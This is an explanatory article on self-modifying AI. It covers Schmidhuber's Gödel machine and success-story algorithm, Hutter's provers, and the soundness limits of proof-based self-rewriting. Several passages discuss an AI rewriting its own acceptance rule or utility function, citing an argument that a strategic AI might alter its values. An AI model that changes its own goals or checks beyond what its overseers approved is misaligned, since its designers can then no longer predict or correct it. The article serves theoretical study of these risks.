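# From the Gödel machine's proof requirement to self-modifying agents validated by tests

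## Programs that rewrite themselves and the rules for accepting a change

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving in a formal logic that the rewrite is useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the design in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and the programs that carry its name today use tests instead of proofs to evaluate changes to their code.

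The idea that machines might improve machines is older than the Gödel machine. Its best-known form comes from a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, which some archives list as Good (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Gödel Machine*, a recorded Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber presented his design as, in a certain sense, a formal version of Good's remarks. A formal version has to specify how a machine would establish that a new design is better than the old one, which Good's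 passage leaves open.

### How a program edits itself

A computer stores a program in memory in the same form as the data the program works on, so a program can read its own instructions and overwrite them. Self-modification is a change that a program makes to its own code, including the code that makes further changes. In ordinary machine learning, people write a learning procedure that adjusts a set of numbers but does not change its own code.

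Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, built a small system that modifies itself. Its program has 50 cells, and each cell holds a table of probabilities over seven possible instructions. To run, the system draws an instruction from the current cell's table, draws the instruction's arguments from the cells that follow, executes the result and moves on. Most of the seven instructions do arithmetic, copy numbers or jump back to the start. One of them, IncProb, raises one probability in one table by 15 percent and rescales the rest. The system draws IncProb from the same tables that IncProb alters, so it can change how often and where it will modify itself. Together, the tables make up the system's policy, the term for everything in a learner that learning can modify.

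The self-modifying agents of the 2020s call a foundation model, a large pretrained model such as a language model, to reason and write code. The agent code surrounds the model and consists of the prompts, the tools (such as a file editor) and the control program that links them. Most current agents of this kind rewrite their agent code and leave the foundation model unchanged.

A bad edit to a self-modifying program can damage its ability to make repairs as well as its output. If an agent rewrites its file editor and the new version drops the last line of every file it saves, the agent has to fix the editor using the broken editor. An old anecdote describes a similar problem in EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to discover rules of thumb and revise its own. Its records showed that rules written by people did better than rules it had generated, so it generated a rule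 to delete all machine-made rules. By luck, the new rule was the first one deleted. Harm can also be delayed, as when an edit improves performance at first but makes later useful edits less likely. Conversely, an edit with no immediate benefit may make later edits easier.

Whether a self-modifying program improves depends heavily on its acceptance rule, the condition a proposed change must meet before the program keeps it. Most edits to working code are bad. When EURISKO swapped one equality test for another in parts of its own code, most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs, and only a few were improvements. If the acceptance rule rejects the bad edits, a program can improve even when most proposals are poor. The rule is also needed when proposals are usually good, because eventually one would break the program.

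A program can judge an edit to its own code by testing it or by predicting its effects through reasoning. Current agents usually test edits on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, such as several hundred programming problems that each come with a test of the answer. The Gödel machine instead reasons from a description of its own code and surroundings to a conclusion about what the edit will do. Explaining how it does this requires some terms from logic.

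### Utility, axioms and proof

A utility function is a formal measure of how good an outcome is. The typical one in Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, is the expected sum of future rewards:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r(t) is the numerical reward the machine receives at the present step t, and T is the last step of its life. E is the average over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probabilities given the present state. For a robot that earns 1 for each hour it keeps running, utility is the number of further hours it can expect to run.

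An axiom system consists of formal statements that a machine accepts without proof, together with inference rules for deriving others from them. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of the input both equal 1.

A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by an inference rule. For example, applying one rule to the axiom just given and the statement that both bits equalled 1 at step 7 yields the theorem that total reward rose by 3 at step 7.

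An axiom system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. If we add an axiom that reward never rises by more than 2 in a step, the system in the example becomes inconsistent as soon as both bits equal 1. This would be disastrous for a machine that acts on proofs, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including that the machine should erase itself.

An axiom system is sound if it proves only true statements. Suppose the hardware actually gives a reward of 2 for the input in question, and we remove the extra axiom. The original axiom, which sets the reward at 3, no longer conflicts with anything else in the system. The system is then consistent but unsound, because it proves false statements about the machine's own reward. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so soundness is the stronger property.

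### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber's earlier acceptance rule requires none of this logic. He introduced it in 1994, and he and his colleagues gave it its standard form, the success-story algorithm, in 1997. It applies to a learner with a single life that runs from time 0 to time T. The clock never resets between tasks, and time spent learning counts like any other time. The learner receives occasional rewards, whose total up to time t is R(t), and aims to collect reward faster than it has so far.

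The algorithm keeps its records on a stack, where entries can be added or removed only at the top. Before each change to its policy, the learner saves a copy of the old values on the stack. At checkpoints, the algorithm adds a tag that records the time and the total reward so far.

1. If the stack holds no tag, add the tag (t, R(t)) and return to work.
2. Otherwise, compute the average reward per unit of time since the newest tag, and the same average since the tag below it. If there is no tag below, use time 0.
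3. If the average since the newest tag is the higher of the two, keep every change, add the tag (t, R(t)) and return to work.
4. If it is not, remove everything above the newest tag and restore the old policy values stored there. Remove that tag as well and go back to step 1.

An invented example shows how changes are undone. The learner reaches a checkpoint every 100 time steps and makes one change right after each of the first four checkpoints. These changes are called A, B, C and D. For simplicity, undoing a change takes no time.

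| Time | Total reward | Average since newest tag | Average since the tag below | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | no tag yet | no tag yet | Add tag (100, 10); learner makes change A |
| 200 | 30 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 30/200 = 0.15 | Keep A; add tag (200, 30); learner makes change B |
| 300 | 60 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 50/200 = 0.25 | Keep B; add tag (300, 60); learner makes change C |
| 400 | 64 | 4/100 = 0.04 | 34/200 = 0.17 | Undo C; remove its tag; compare again |
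| 400 | 64 | 34/200 = 0.17 | 54/300 = 0.18 | Undo B; remove its tag; compare again |
| 400 | 64 | 54/300 = 0.18 | 64/400 = 0.16 | Keep A; add tag (400, 64); learner makes change D |
| 500 | 94 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 84/400 = 0.21 | Keep D; add tag (500, 94) |

The algorithm undoes change C because reward fell almost to zero after it. It also undoes B, even though reward came in at 0.30 per step right after B, the best rate up to then, and fell only once C was in place. Because the averages run up to the present, the slump after C also lowers B's average, to just below A's. The algorithm has no more precise way to determine which change caused the slump.

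The same feature lets it credit a change for its long-term effects. A change that brought no reward itself but helped a later change succeed shares credit for the later reward. If reward is poor enough for a while, the system can still remove changes further down the stack that it kept at earlier checkpoints.

What a checkpoint guarantees is an ordering. If t₁ to tₖ are the times of the surviving tags, from oldest to newest, and t is the present, then just before the algorithm adds its new tag:

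R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

Schmidhuber and colleagues call this the success-story criterion. In the example, the criterion at time 500 is 0.188 < 0.21 < 0.30. Comparing the top two tags is enough to verify the whole chain, because the older averages were already in order when the newest tag was added to the stack, and a good recent stretch raises the average over a short period more than the average over a long one.

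The choice of checkpoints matters too. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) set out the earliest version, in which the comparison takes place after every instruction except during a series of self-modifications, which the learner ends with a special instruction. Schmidhuber gave two reasons for this grace period: reward may arrive long after the change that earned it, and two changes may help together even though each does harm alone. A learner could use the special instruction to delay the comparison, but the time still counts and lowers its average. In this version, the learner can rewrite its way of learning but not its acceptance rule, which Schmidhuber labelled unmodifiable.

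Few changes survived in practice. In a 1997 experiment, the system with 50 cells had to learn a series of arithmetic functions, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials it computed the last one almost perfectly. The experimenters estimated that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. The system made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 were still in force at the end. Its use of IncProb rose steeply soon after the start and dropped when little remained to learn. The comparison with random search somewhat overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the system also benefited from tasks that became gradually harder.

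A maze experiment from the same paper isolates the effect of undoing changes. The learner searched for short programs that lead to a goal, and after each success it raised the probabilities of the instructions in the winning program. With each variant at its best learning rate, the learner used 1.82 million steps in all and ended with 996 changes in force without the success-story algorithm, compared with 873,000 steps and 63 changes with it. At many other learning rates the learner without undoing failed on some goals, while the version with undoing solved every task at every rate tried. Part of the gain came from undoing changes that suited one goal but hindered the search for the next. After the fifth goal, the probabilities fitted that goal's shortest solution so closely that the sixth became hard to find. When time passed without enough reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes,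 and the search for the sixth goal sped up.

### Why Schmidhuber moved from testing to proof

Testing came before proof in this line of work. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 1994 that the learner never has a proof that a given change caused the extra reward. Each change gets one trial, in a life that does not repeat. A fluke can pass for an improvement, and a harmful change can survive because later good ones outweigh it. The 1997 paper added that no scheme of this sort is guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward in a general environment. A learner can satisfy the success-story criterion by never changing anything.

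Another limitation, which better measurement would not fix, is that the algorithm compares a change only with the learner's own past and not with other changes the learner could have made. Suppose change A doubled the rate of reward from 0.10 to 0.20 but made further improvement almost impossible. The average since A would always stay above the lifetime average, so the algorithm would keep A at every checkpoint, no matter how much more reward a different change might have brought.

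In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn*, a survey of his own work, Schmidhuber (2020) wrote that he developed the Gödel machine because the earlier success-story algorithm did not guarantee optimality. In the 2003 paper, he called the new method theoretically much more powerful because the older one measures how useful past changes were and does not necessarily favour provably optimal ones. A Gödel machine must prove that making a rewrite is better than continuing to search for others, so it also takes untried alternatives into account. Schmidhuber added that measuring the value of a way of behaving over a learner's whole life would take that whole life, so the learner could test only one, while a proof may establish the outcome in advance and much faster. He still saw a use for the older method, which could supply a Gödel machine's initial program.

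The claim that the Gödel machine is more powerful rests on what a proof would establish if the machine found one, whereas the learners of the 1990s, which tested their changes, had actually been run. The self-modifying agents of the 2020s, including the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, returned to testing. They run a changed agent on a benchmark and judge the change by its score.

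## How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine changes its code only after it has derived a target theorem. This theorem states formally that switching to new code at a given moment has higher utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. To derive it, the machine needs an exact description of its own hardware and software. Schmidhuber worked out such a description for one representative machine in his 2003 paper, which he revised up to 2006.

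### The machine and its software

The machine runs on a computer with a single life of T steps, where T may be unknown. Its state s at any step is the whole content of the computer's memory, written as one long string of bits. A fixed hardware rule, F, produces each state from the one before it and from the state of the environment, Env:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Some stretches of this string have names. The clock, *time*, holds the number of the current step, and the hardware advances it. The variable x holds the latest input from the environment and changes only after a program requests new input. The variable y holds the output, such as a command to a robot's motors. The software, p, is another stretch of the string.

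The initial software, p(1), has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver, e(1), interacts with the environment and can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for proofs that a rewrite is useful. Bas Steunebrink, who worked on an implementation, called the two parts Solver and Searcher in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013).

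The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that output proofs. A proof technique may read any part of the state, including the software that is running it, but it may write only in a reserved area. That area contains some scratch space, the proof under construction and a string called *switchprog*, which is a candidate program for rewriting the machine. As Schmidhuber noted in *The New AI*, the machine normally does not execute switchprog, so the candidate is only data until a proof succeeds. Once switchprog runs, it may rewrite everything except the parts that the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock and the input, according to *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009).

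In this notation, the utility function from the previous section becomes:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

The vertical bar means "given", and μ is the probability distribution that governs the environment's reactions. A designer who does not know μ specifies only a set M of distributions that contains it. The sum begins at the current time, so it excludes reward already collected. Time spent on proof search still matters, because a machine that searches for a thousand steps has a thousand fewer in which to use what it finds. If the machine's actions can lengthen its life, the extra steps count too. A designer could also choose a different measure, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time, as long as the axioms can express it.

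### What the axioms describe

The proof searcher contains an axiom system, A, with six kinds of axiom.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How one step of computation changes the memory | Unless it has to jump, the processor moves on to the next instruction |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the costs of computing and acting | Total reward rises by 3 when two particular input bits both equal 1 |
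| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability theory and operations on strings of bits | The standard rules for expected values |
| Initial state | The content of the memory at step 1, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Utility is the expected sum of future rewards |

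Schmidhuber wrote out the hardware example in full. Bits 1 to 64 of the state hold the instruction pointer, which is the address of the instruction that the processor will execute next, and bit 65 indicates whether to jump elsewhere. With s₁:₆₄(t) for the first 64 bits at step t, the axiom reads:

For all t and n, if 1 < t < T, 0 < n < 2⁶⁴ − 1, s₁:₆₄(t) encodes n, and s₆₅(t) = 0, then s₁:₆₄(t + 1) encodes n + 1.

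A full set of such axioms covers every instruction of the processor. A proof can therefore derive a program's effects step by step, without the program being run. This also applies to the proof searcher, which is itself a program.

Environment axioms can range from stating only that a computable probability distribution generates the inputs to predicting every input exactly. The uncertainty axioms let the machine reason from incomplete information. In one of Schmidhuber's sample theorems, a certain pattern in the memory and the input implies that another pattern will appear in the input within the next 15,597 steps with probability above 0.998. The theorem holds for every distribution in M. A machine can thus prove that a future input is likely even when it cannot predict that input with certainty.

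### How a program can contain its own description

The initial state axioms describe the initial software, which itself contains the axioms. This looks circular, because a description that includes itself seems to need an endless series of smaller copies, each nested inside the last.

The problem would be real if the description had to be a literal copy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give the short argument: any part of a finite string that is not the whole string is shorter than the whole, so it cannot be an exact copy of it. A program can instead store instructions for producing its own text. Programs that do this and print the result are known as quines. Here is one in the programming language Python, slightly simplified from an example by Zhang and colleagues:

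`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template, and `%r` marks a gap in it. The final command fills the gap with the template itself, including the quotation marks, turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, and prints the result, which is identical to the line above. The program can do this without storing a complete copy of itself because it uses the same text twice, as the template and as the filling.

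A Gödel machine can obtain its initial state axioms in the same way. A routine in the software reconstructs the text of p(1), including the routine's own text, and the machine can then derive an axiom about any stretch of bits from that text. Schmidhuber answered the objection with a single remark, that some software may include a program that can print the software. The description never needs updating because it covers only the memory at step 1. The hardware axioms connect that initial state to later ones.

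### Six instructions for building proofs

Proof techniques can calculate freely in their scratch space. To work on the proof or the candidate rewrite, they have six special instructions:

- `get-axiom(n)` adds the n-th axiom to the proof.
- `apply-rule(k, m, n)` applies the k-th inference rule to theorems m and n and adds the result.
- `delete-theorem(m)` removes theorem m to free memory, after which no later step can use it.
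- `set-switchprog(m, n)` copies bits m to n of the scratch space into switchprog.
- `state2theorem(m, n)` adds a theorem that reports the present content of bits m to n of the state.
- `check()` tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem and, if it is, prepares the switch.

A shorter account by Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, has the same list without `delete-theorem`, which only saves memory.

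A proof technique can add only an axiom, the result of a valid inference or an observation to the proof, so it cannot simply insert the statement it is supposed to derive. If it calls `apply-rule` with a rule that does not fit the two theorems, the searcher interrupts it and adds nothing. The searcher can therefore try arbitrary programs, most of them useless, without risking an invalid step in the proof. Because every line was valid when it was added, the searcher does not have to recheck a finished proof line by line, and `check()` only has to recognise the form of the last line.

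The Gödel machine's proof instructions exclude invalid reasoning, so its theorems are true if its axioms and observations are true. Schmidhuber concluded that no incorrect theorem can enter the proof, but this requires true axioms, and the instruction `get-axiom` does not check whether an axiom is true before adding it.

### Turning an observation into a theorem

The instruction `state2theorem` adds a line that is neither an axiom nor an inference from earlier lines. Suppose a proof technique calls `state2theorem(6, 9)` at step 7,770,000. The instruction looks at bits 6 to 9 and may return the theorem

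s₆:₉(7775555) = 1001

which states that these four bits had the values 1, 0, 0 and 1 at step 7,775,555. The 5,555 steps in between went into a preliminary check and into reading the clock, which itself takes time.

Without observations, the machine could reason only from its initial state and its general assumptions about the environment, not from the particular inputs it had received. In the previous section's sample proof about reward, this instruction would supply the statement about the two input bits. Observation can also replace a long derivation, since running a program and reading its output is sometimes quicker than deducing the output from the code.

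A value may change while the machine is reading it. For example, the instruction pointer changes at almost every step, including the steps of the reading routine, so any record of it would immediately be out of date. A wrong record could contradict the hardware axioms, and the machine could use that contradiction to prove any rewrite useful. `state2theorem` therefore first checks whether the requested bits might change during the reading, and does nothing if they might.

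The hardware could partly solve this problem by saving a copy of its fast-changing values every few steps, or a proof could work out the pointer's value at a given step from the code that was running. The machine will still be unable to determine some values. Schmidhuber compared this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since in both cases measuring something disturbs it.

### The target theorem

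All this serves to derive a statement of the following form:

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

Here u is the utility function, t₁ is a particular step, and s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the machine and the environment at that step. *Switchbit* is a single bit in memory, initially 0, that determines whether the machine will switch to the candidate program. The symbol ⊕ means that we take the state at t₁ and set switchbit to the value in brackets, whatever its actual value, leaving everything else unchanged. The two sides of the inequality therefore describe the same machine and environment, except for that one bit.

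The formula refers to the new code only through s(t₁), which includes the candidate program because switchprog is part of the memory. To derive the theorem, a proof technique has to establish what the program in switchprog would do if it received control at t₁, and what would happen if it did not. Only t₁ varies in the formula from one target theorem to another.

The step t₁ has to lie in the future because proving takes time. The utility of a switch depends on the machine's state and its remaining lifetime, and both change while the proof search runs. A theorem about the moment when the search began would therefore come too late to act on. Suppose a proof technique starts at step 1,000,000 and chooses t₁ = 1,500,000. If it finishes at step 1,400,000, the machine still has 100,000 steps to prepare the switch. If it finishes at step 1,499,999, the theorem is still true, but the one remaining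 step is probably too few to prepare the switch.

Once the target theorem stands at the end of the proof, `check()` carries out the rest:

1. It tests whether enough time remains to set switchbit before the clock reaches t₁. If not, it stops, and the machine carries on with its old code.
2. If there is enough time, it sets switchbit to 1. No other instruction can do this.
3. It reads the clock repeatedly until t₁ has passed, so that switchbit really did equal 1 at t₁, as the left side of the theorem assumes.
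4. It transfers control to switchprog, which carries out the rewrite.

The rewrite could be as small as changing how the problem solver and the proof searcher share the available time, or adding a useful theorem to the axioms to shorten later proofs. It could also replace all of p, including the proof searcher, the axioms and `check()` itself. Unlike Schmidhuber's 1994 learner, a Gödel machine can therefore replace its own acceptance rule, provided it first proves under the existing rule that doing so is useful.

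### The comparison with continuing to search

The target theorem requires more than that the new code be better than the old. If switchbit stays at 0, the old software keeps running, including the proof searcher, which may find another rewrite a moment later. The right side of the inequality therefore includes the value of everything the machine might still discover if it waited.

In an invented example, the machine has 1,000 steps left at t₁ and earns 1 unit of reward per step. If left alone, its searcher is certain after 100 steps to find and install a program that earns 3 per step, so waiting is worth 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. The current candidate would earn 2 per step from the start, assuming for simplicity that the switch takes no time.

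Suppose the candidate doubles the machine's present rate of reward but deletes the proof searcher. The better program then never arrives, so switching is worth 1,000 × 2 = 2,000, which is less than the 2,800 from not switching. The target theorem is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. If the candidate keeps the searcher, the better program still arrives after 100 steps. Switching is then worth 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900, so the machine should switch.

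The success-story algorithm, by contrast, would keep the candidate that deletes the searcher as long as the reward per step stayed above its earlier average. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, which the next section covers, depends on the target theorem accounting for the missed alternatives. A proof therefore has to cover programs the searcher has not yet found.

Schmidhuber also described a relaxed version of the target theorem, which replaces > with ≥. The machine may then switch as soon as it can prove that switching is no worse than continuing to search. His example is an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may still be able to prove that it should change its evening plans and set off at once, and that doing so leaves the route open to later improvement. Small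 rewrites like this are often easier to justify than a complete redesign because they affect fewer of the machine's later options.

### Two rewrites that should be easy to prove

A proof only has to establish which side of the inequality is greater, not calculate the utility on either side. Schmidhuber gave two examples where this should be easy, but he included no numbers and did not write out the proofs.

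In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine's initial problem solver is AIXI(t,l), a general agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Before its first action, AIXI(t,l) goes through an extremely long set-up phase, during which it earns no reward. The best possible behaviour in the example's environment is to press a lever repeatedly. The axioms are simple enough to allow a short proof that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

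As an example of how the proof might go, suppose the lever gives 1 unit of reward per step and the axioms state that nothing gives more. At t₁ the machine has 1,000,000 steps left, and the set-up would take another 400,000. The candidate takes 10 steps to replace the problem solver with a loop that presses the lever, so switching yields 999,990 units of reward.

If the machine does not switch and never finds another rewrite, it earns no reward for 400,000 steps and at most 1 per step after that, for a total of at most 600,000. The proof must also cover the possibility of a later switch. If deriving another target theorem and acting on it takes at least 50 steps, during which the machine still earns nothing, waiting earns at most 999,950. The candidate is better in both cases. The proof does not depend on what AIXI(t,l) would have done after its set-up, because an upper limit on the reward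 is enough.

In the other example, the candidate cuts a subroutine of the proof searcher from 1,000 steps per call to 500. Suppose the searcher will call it a million times. Installing the new version takes 10,000 steps and saves 500 million. Nobody can calculate the utility of installing it or of keeping the old version, since both depend on what the searcher will discover.

The comparison may still be manageable. If the new subroutine always returns the same results as the old one, the faster searcher can try the same proof techniques in the same order, so it should find whatever the slow searcher would have found, but earlier. The unknown value of that discovery then appears on both sides of the inequality.

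Schmidhuber wrote that it "may be easy" to prove such a speed-up worthwhile. But a proof technique that reads the clock or the current input can produce a different result when it runs at a different time, so a proof would have to show that these differences do not outweigh the gain. With the strict version of the target theorem, it would also have to show that the saved time is useful. If there were nothing left to discover and no other use for the time, the two sides of the theorem's inequality would be equal.

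### Hutter's systems and their fixed provers

Hutter had already designed two systems that search for proofs about programs. Neither can alter its own proof searcher.

HSEARCH is Schmidhuber's name for an algorithm that computes a mathematically specified function as fast as possible. In Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, three processes run in parallel:

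- One process receives 10 percent of the computing time and goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program computes the required function for every input within a certain time bound.
- Another, also with 10 percent, calculates these time bounds for the input at hand.
- The last, with 80 percent, runs the program that has the lowest bound so far.

For any program p that provably solves the problem with a provable time bound t_p(x) on input x, the total time is at most

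5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where d_p and c_p do not depend on x. Hutter could reduce the factor of 5 to slightly above 4, while Schmidhuber's paper credits HSEARCH with a factor close to 1. The constant c_p matters more in practice. It covers the time needed to reach the right proof in the list of all proofs, and it roughly doubles with every additional bit in the proof's length. For a proof of only 100 bits, it already exceeds 10³² steps. On large enough inputs this is negligible compared with the rest of the computation, but such inputs may never occur.

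AIXI(t,l) applies a similar idea to an agent that acts in an unknown environment. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) presented it as superior to any other agent within the same limits on time and program size. During set-up, AIXI(t,l) checks every possible proof up to a fixed length. It keeps the programs of at most l bits, running for at most t steps per action, that provably never overestimate their own future reward. Before each action, it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* puts the number of proofs to check at 2 to the power of their maximum length in bits, which is about 10³⁰ for a length of 100. Choosing each action takes time on the order of t · 2^l.

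Theorists usually describe such slowdowns in O-notation, which ignores constant factors, so both systems look efficient despite their huge constants. But those constants matter to a utility function that counts every step of a finite life. Schmidhuber estimated that they typically exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and neither system can ever reduce them, because its prover lies outside the part that it can improve. A Gödel machine may rewrite its prover as soon as it proves that this is worthwhile.

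A Gödel machine also has less to prove than HSEARCH, which needs a program that is correct for every input even if the user wants the answer for only one. The Gödel machine needs to prove only what affects its own utility. It can even start with AIXI(t,l) or HSEARCH as its problem solver and replace it later.

These advantages depend on the machine finding the proofs. Like Hutter's systems, the machine also has a large constant computational overhead, which comes from its initial searcher and lasts until the first useful rewrite.

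## What the proof guarantees, and on which assumptions

The Global Optimality Theorem is the main guarantee that Schmidhuber derived for the Gödel machine. It applies to every rewrite that the machine carries out after proving a target theorem. If the machine's utility function can be written as a formula and its axiom system A is consistent, then:

utility of running switchprog now > utility of waiting for the proof searcher to produce another switchprog later

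The proof takes only a few lines:

1. The target theorem compares switching with waiting, and the utility of waiting includes every candidate that the searcher would go on to find and install.
2. Suppose waiting were at least as good as switching. The target theorem would then be false, and Schmidhuber argued that a consistent axiom system could not have proved it.
3. The machine has proved it, so switching is better.

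With the relaxed target theorem, the conclusion is only that switching is at least as good as waiting. In both versions, the conclusion restates the target theorem in words. The proof adds the step from "A proves this" to "this is true", which depends on what we assume about A.

### Schmidhuber's claims for the theorem

A search that accepts any small improvement can get stuck at a local maximum, a program that no small change improves even though a much better program exists. Schmidhuber argued that the Gödel machine has no local maxima. Its target theorem mentions only one candidate, but it compares that candidate with waiting, and the value of waiting already includes the alternatives. In the previous section's example, the machine rejected a rewrite that would have doubled its reward but deleted a searcher that was about to triple it.

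The theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. If the machine never proves a target theorem, it keeps running its initial software, however poor, and the theorem still holds.

Schmidhuber also claimed that the design collapses all levels of learning to learn into one. A learner may improve how it learns, how it improves its learning, and so on. In a Gödel machine, a single inequality covers all these levels, because the utility of a rewrite includes the effects of every later rewrite it makes possible. He gave the same answer to the worry that a later rewrite might ruin the machine, since the first rewrite must be useful with all its consequences taken into account.

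This guarantee concerns expected total reward, so it does not rule out a harmful rewrite later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and would earn 1,000 units of reward by waiting. A candidate program earns 2 units per step but has a 1 percent chance of rewriting itself halfway through into something that earns nothing. Its expected reward is 0.99 × 2,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,990, so the machine should switch. The proof also has to cover any rewrites the new software will accept based on its own proofs, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

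A further claim is that the machine will not replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises huge rewards for nothing. Take a delivery robot whose utility is the number of parcels it will deliver. A candidate that sets the utility function to a constant million would leave the robot with nothing to gain from delivering parcels. Both sides of the target theorem use the present function, which counts parcels, so switching comes out worse and the theorem is false.

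The machine may still change its utility function if the present one favours the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argued in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI might have a motive to do this when others can partly observe its utility function. A different function could help it to cooperate, bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. For example, if a customer trades only with robots that care about the customer's losses, a robot that cares only about delivering parcels might deliver more of them if it started to care about those losses too.

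### Why consistency is not enough

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Suppose we add an axiom stating that PA is inconsistent, meaning that some finite proof in PA ends in a contradiction. Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, and if it is, the new axiom is false.

The enlarged system is unsound but consistent. If it were inconsistent, PA could derive a contradiction from the assumption that PA is inconsistent, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that.

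A Gödel machine with these axioms could prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful. In an invented example, the machine has no limit on its running time. At step t₁, and only then, it can give up a job worth 100 units of reward for the chance to win 1,000 units by finding a contradiction in PA.

The candidate program gives up the job and checks every proof in PA, one after another. The machine's axioms imply that this search will succeed, so switching is worth 1,000 and staying is worth 100. In reality the search never ends and the machine earns nothing. The axiom system is consistent, yet the conclusion of the Global Optimality Theorem is false in this case.

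The theorem therefore requires A to be sound at least for target theorems, meaning that every target theorem A proves must be true. Consistency is enough in the special case where A contains enough true axioms to calculate both sides of the inequality in finitely many steps. A then proves the correct answer and, being consistent, cannot also prove the wrong one. If the machine in the example had a known lifetime of a million steps, its axioms would be enough to calculate that the search finds nothing in that time. Schmidhuber's machine has a finite lifetime, although its length may be unknown. But the calculation also requires true axioms about the hardware and the environment, and consistency does not ensure that those are true.

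The machine cannot settle the matter by proving that A is consistent, because Gödel's theorem applies to A as well. A designer cannot just make the axioms stronger either. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warned in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that an agent with too much power to reason about its successors may become inconsistent and make obviously bad rewrites, while an agent with too little cannot approve even obviously good ones.

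### Wrong axioms about the hardware or the environment

The hardware axioms in Schmidhuber's main example describe a computer that never makes a mistake, but bits in real memory occasionally flip. He suggested extending the machine's probability calculations to its own hardware. The machine could then derive only statements that are true with some probability, rather than certain theorems. He thought this might be the most realistic version, since all physical hardware makes errors.

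Probabilities would also prevent some contradictions. If the axioms predict an input with certainty and a different one arrives, the observation contradicts them, but a prediction with a probability of 99.8 percent can fail without a contradiction.

Schmidhuber did not specify how probable a target theorem must be before the machine acts on it. Small error rates add up over a long proof. If each line of a million-line proof has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a hardware error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.1 percent. With a one-in-a-million chance per line, it is about 63 percent.

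The axioms may also contain the wrong probabilities or describe the wrong environment. Suppose that, under the axioms, a lever gives 1 unit of reward per press for as long as the machine runs, but the real lever jams after 1,000 presses. The machine can then give a valid proof that it should only press the lever, and the conclusion will be false. A designer can reduce this risk by enlarging M, the set of distributions that the environment might follow. The machine then has to prove that a rewrite is useful under every distribution in M, so fewer rewrites will qualify.

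The success-story algorithm measures reward after each change, so it could respond to the jammed lever by undoing the change at a later checkpoint. The Gödel machine's acceptance rule includes no such check, so whether the machine recovers depends on what the new software still contains.

### Optimal relative to the proof searcher

Schmidhuber noted that the theorem's optimality is relative to the initial proof searcher the designer chooses. With a worse searcher, waiting for a better rewrite is worth less, so a worse rewrite can be optimal.

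In the example with the reward-tripling program, waiting was worth 2,800 units of reward and switching to the candidate that deletes the searcher was worth 2,000, so the machine waited. If the searcher would never find the reward-tripling program, waiting would be worth only 1,000, so the machine would switch. Both decisions are optimal in the theorem's sense, although the machine that waits ends up with 800 more units of reward.

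Optimality is also relative to what can be proved from the axiom system A. Gödel showed that any consistent axiom system that includes enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these may be about useful rewrites. Schmidhuber acknowledged that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem. Limited time and memory rule out more rewrites, because they keep the machine from finding some proofs that exist.

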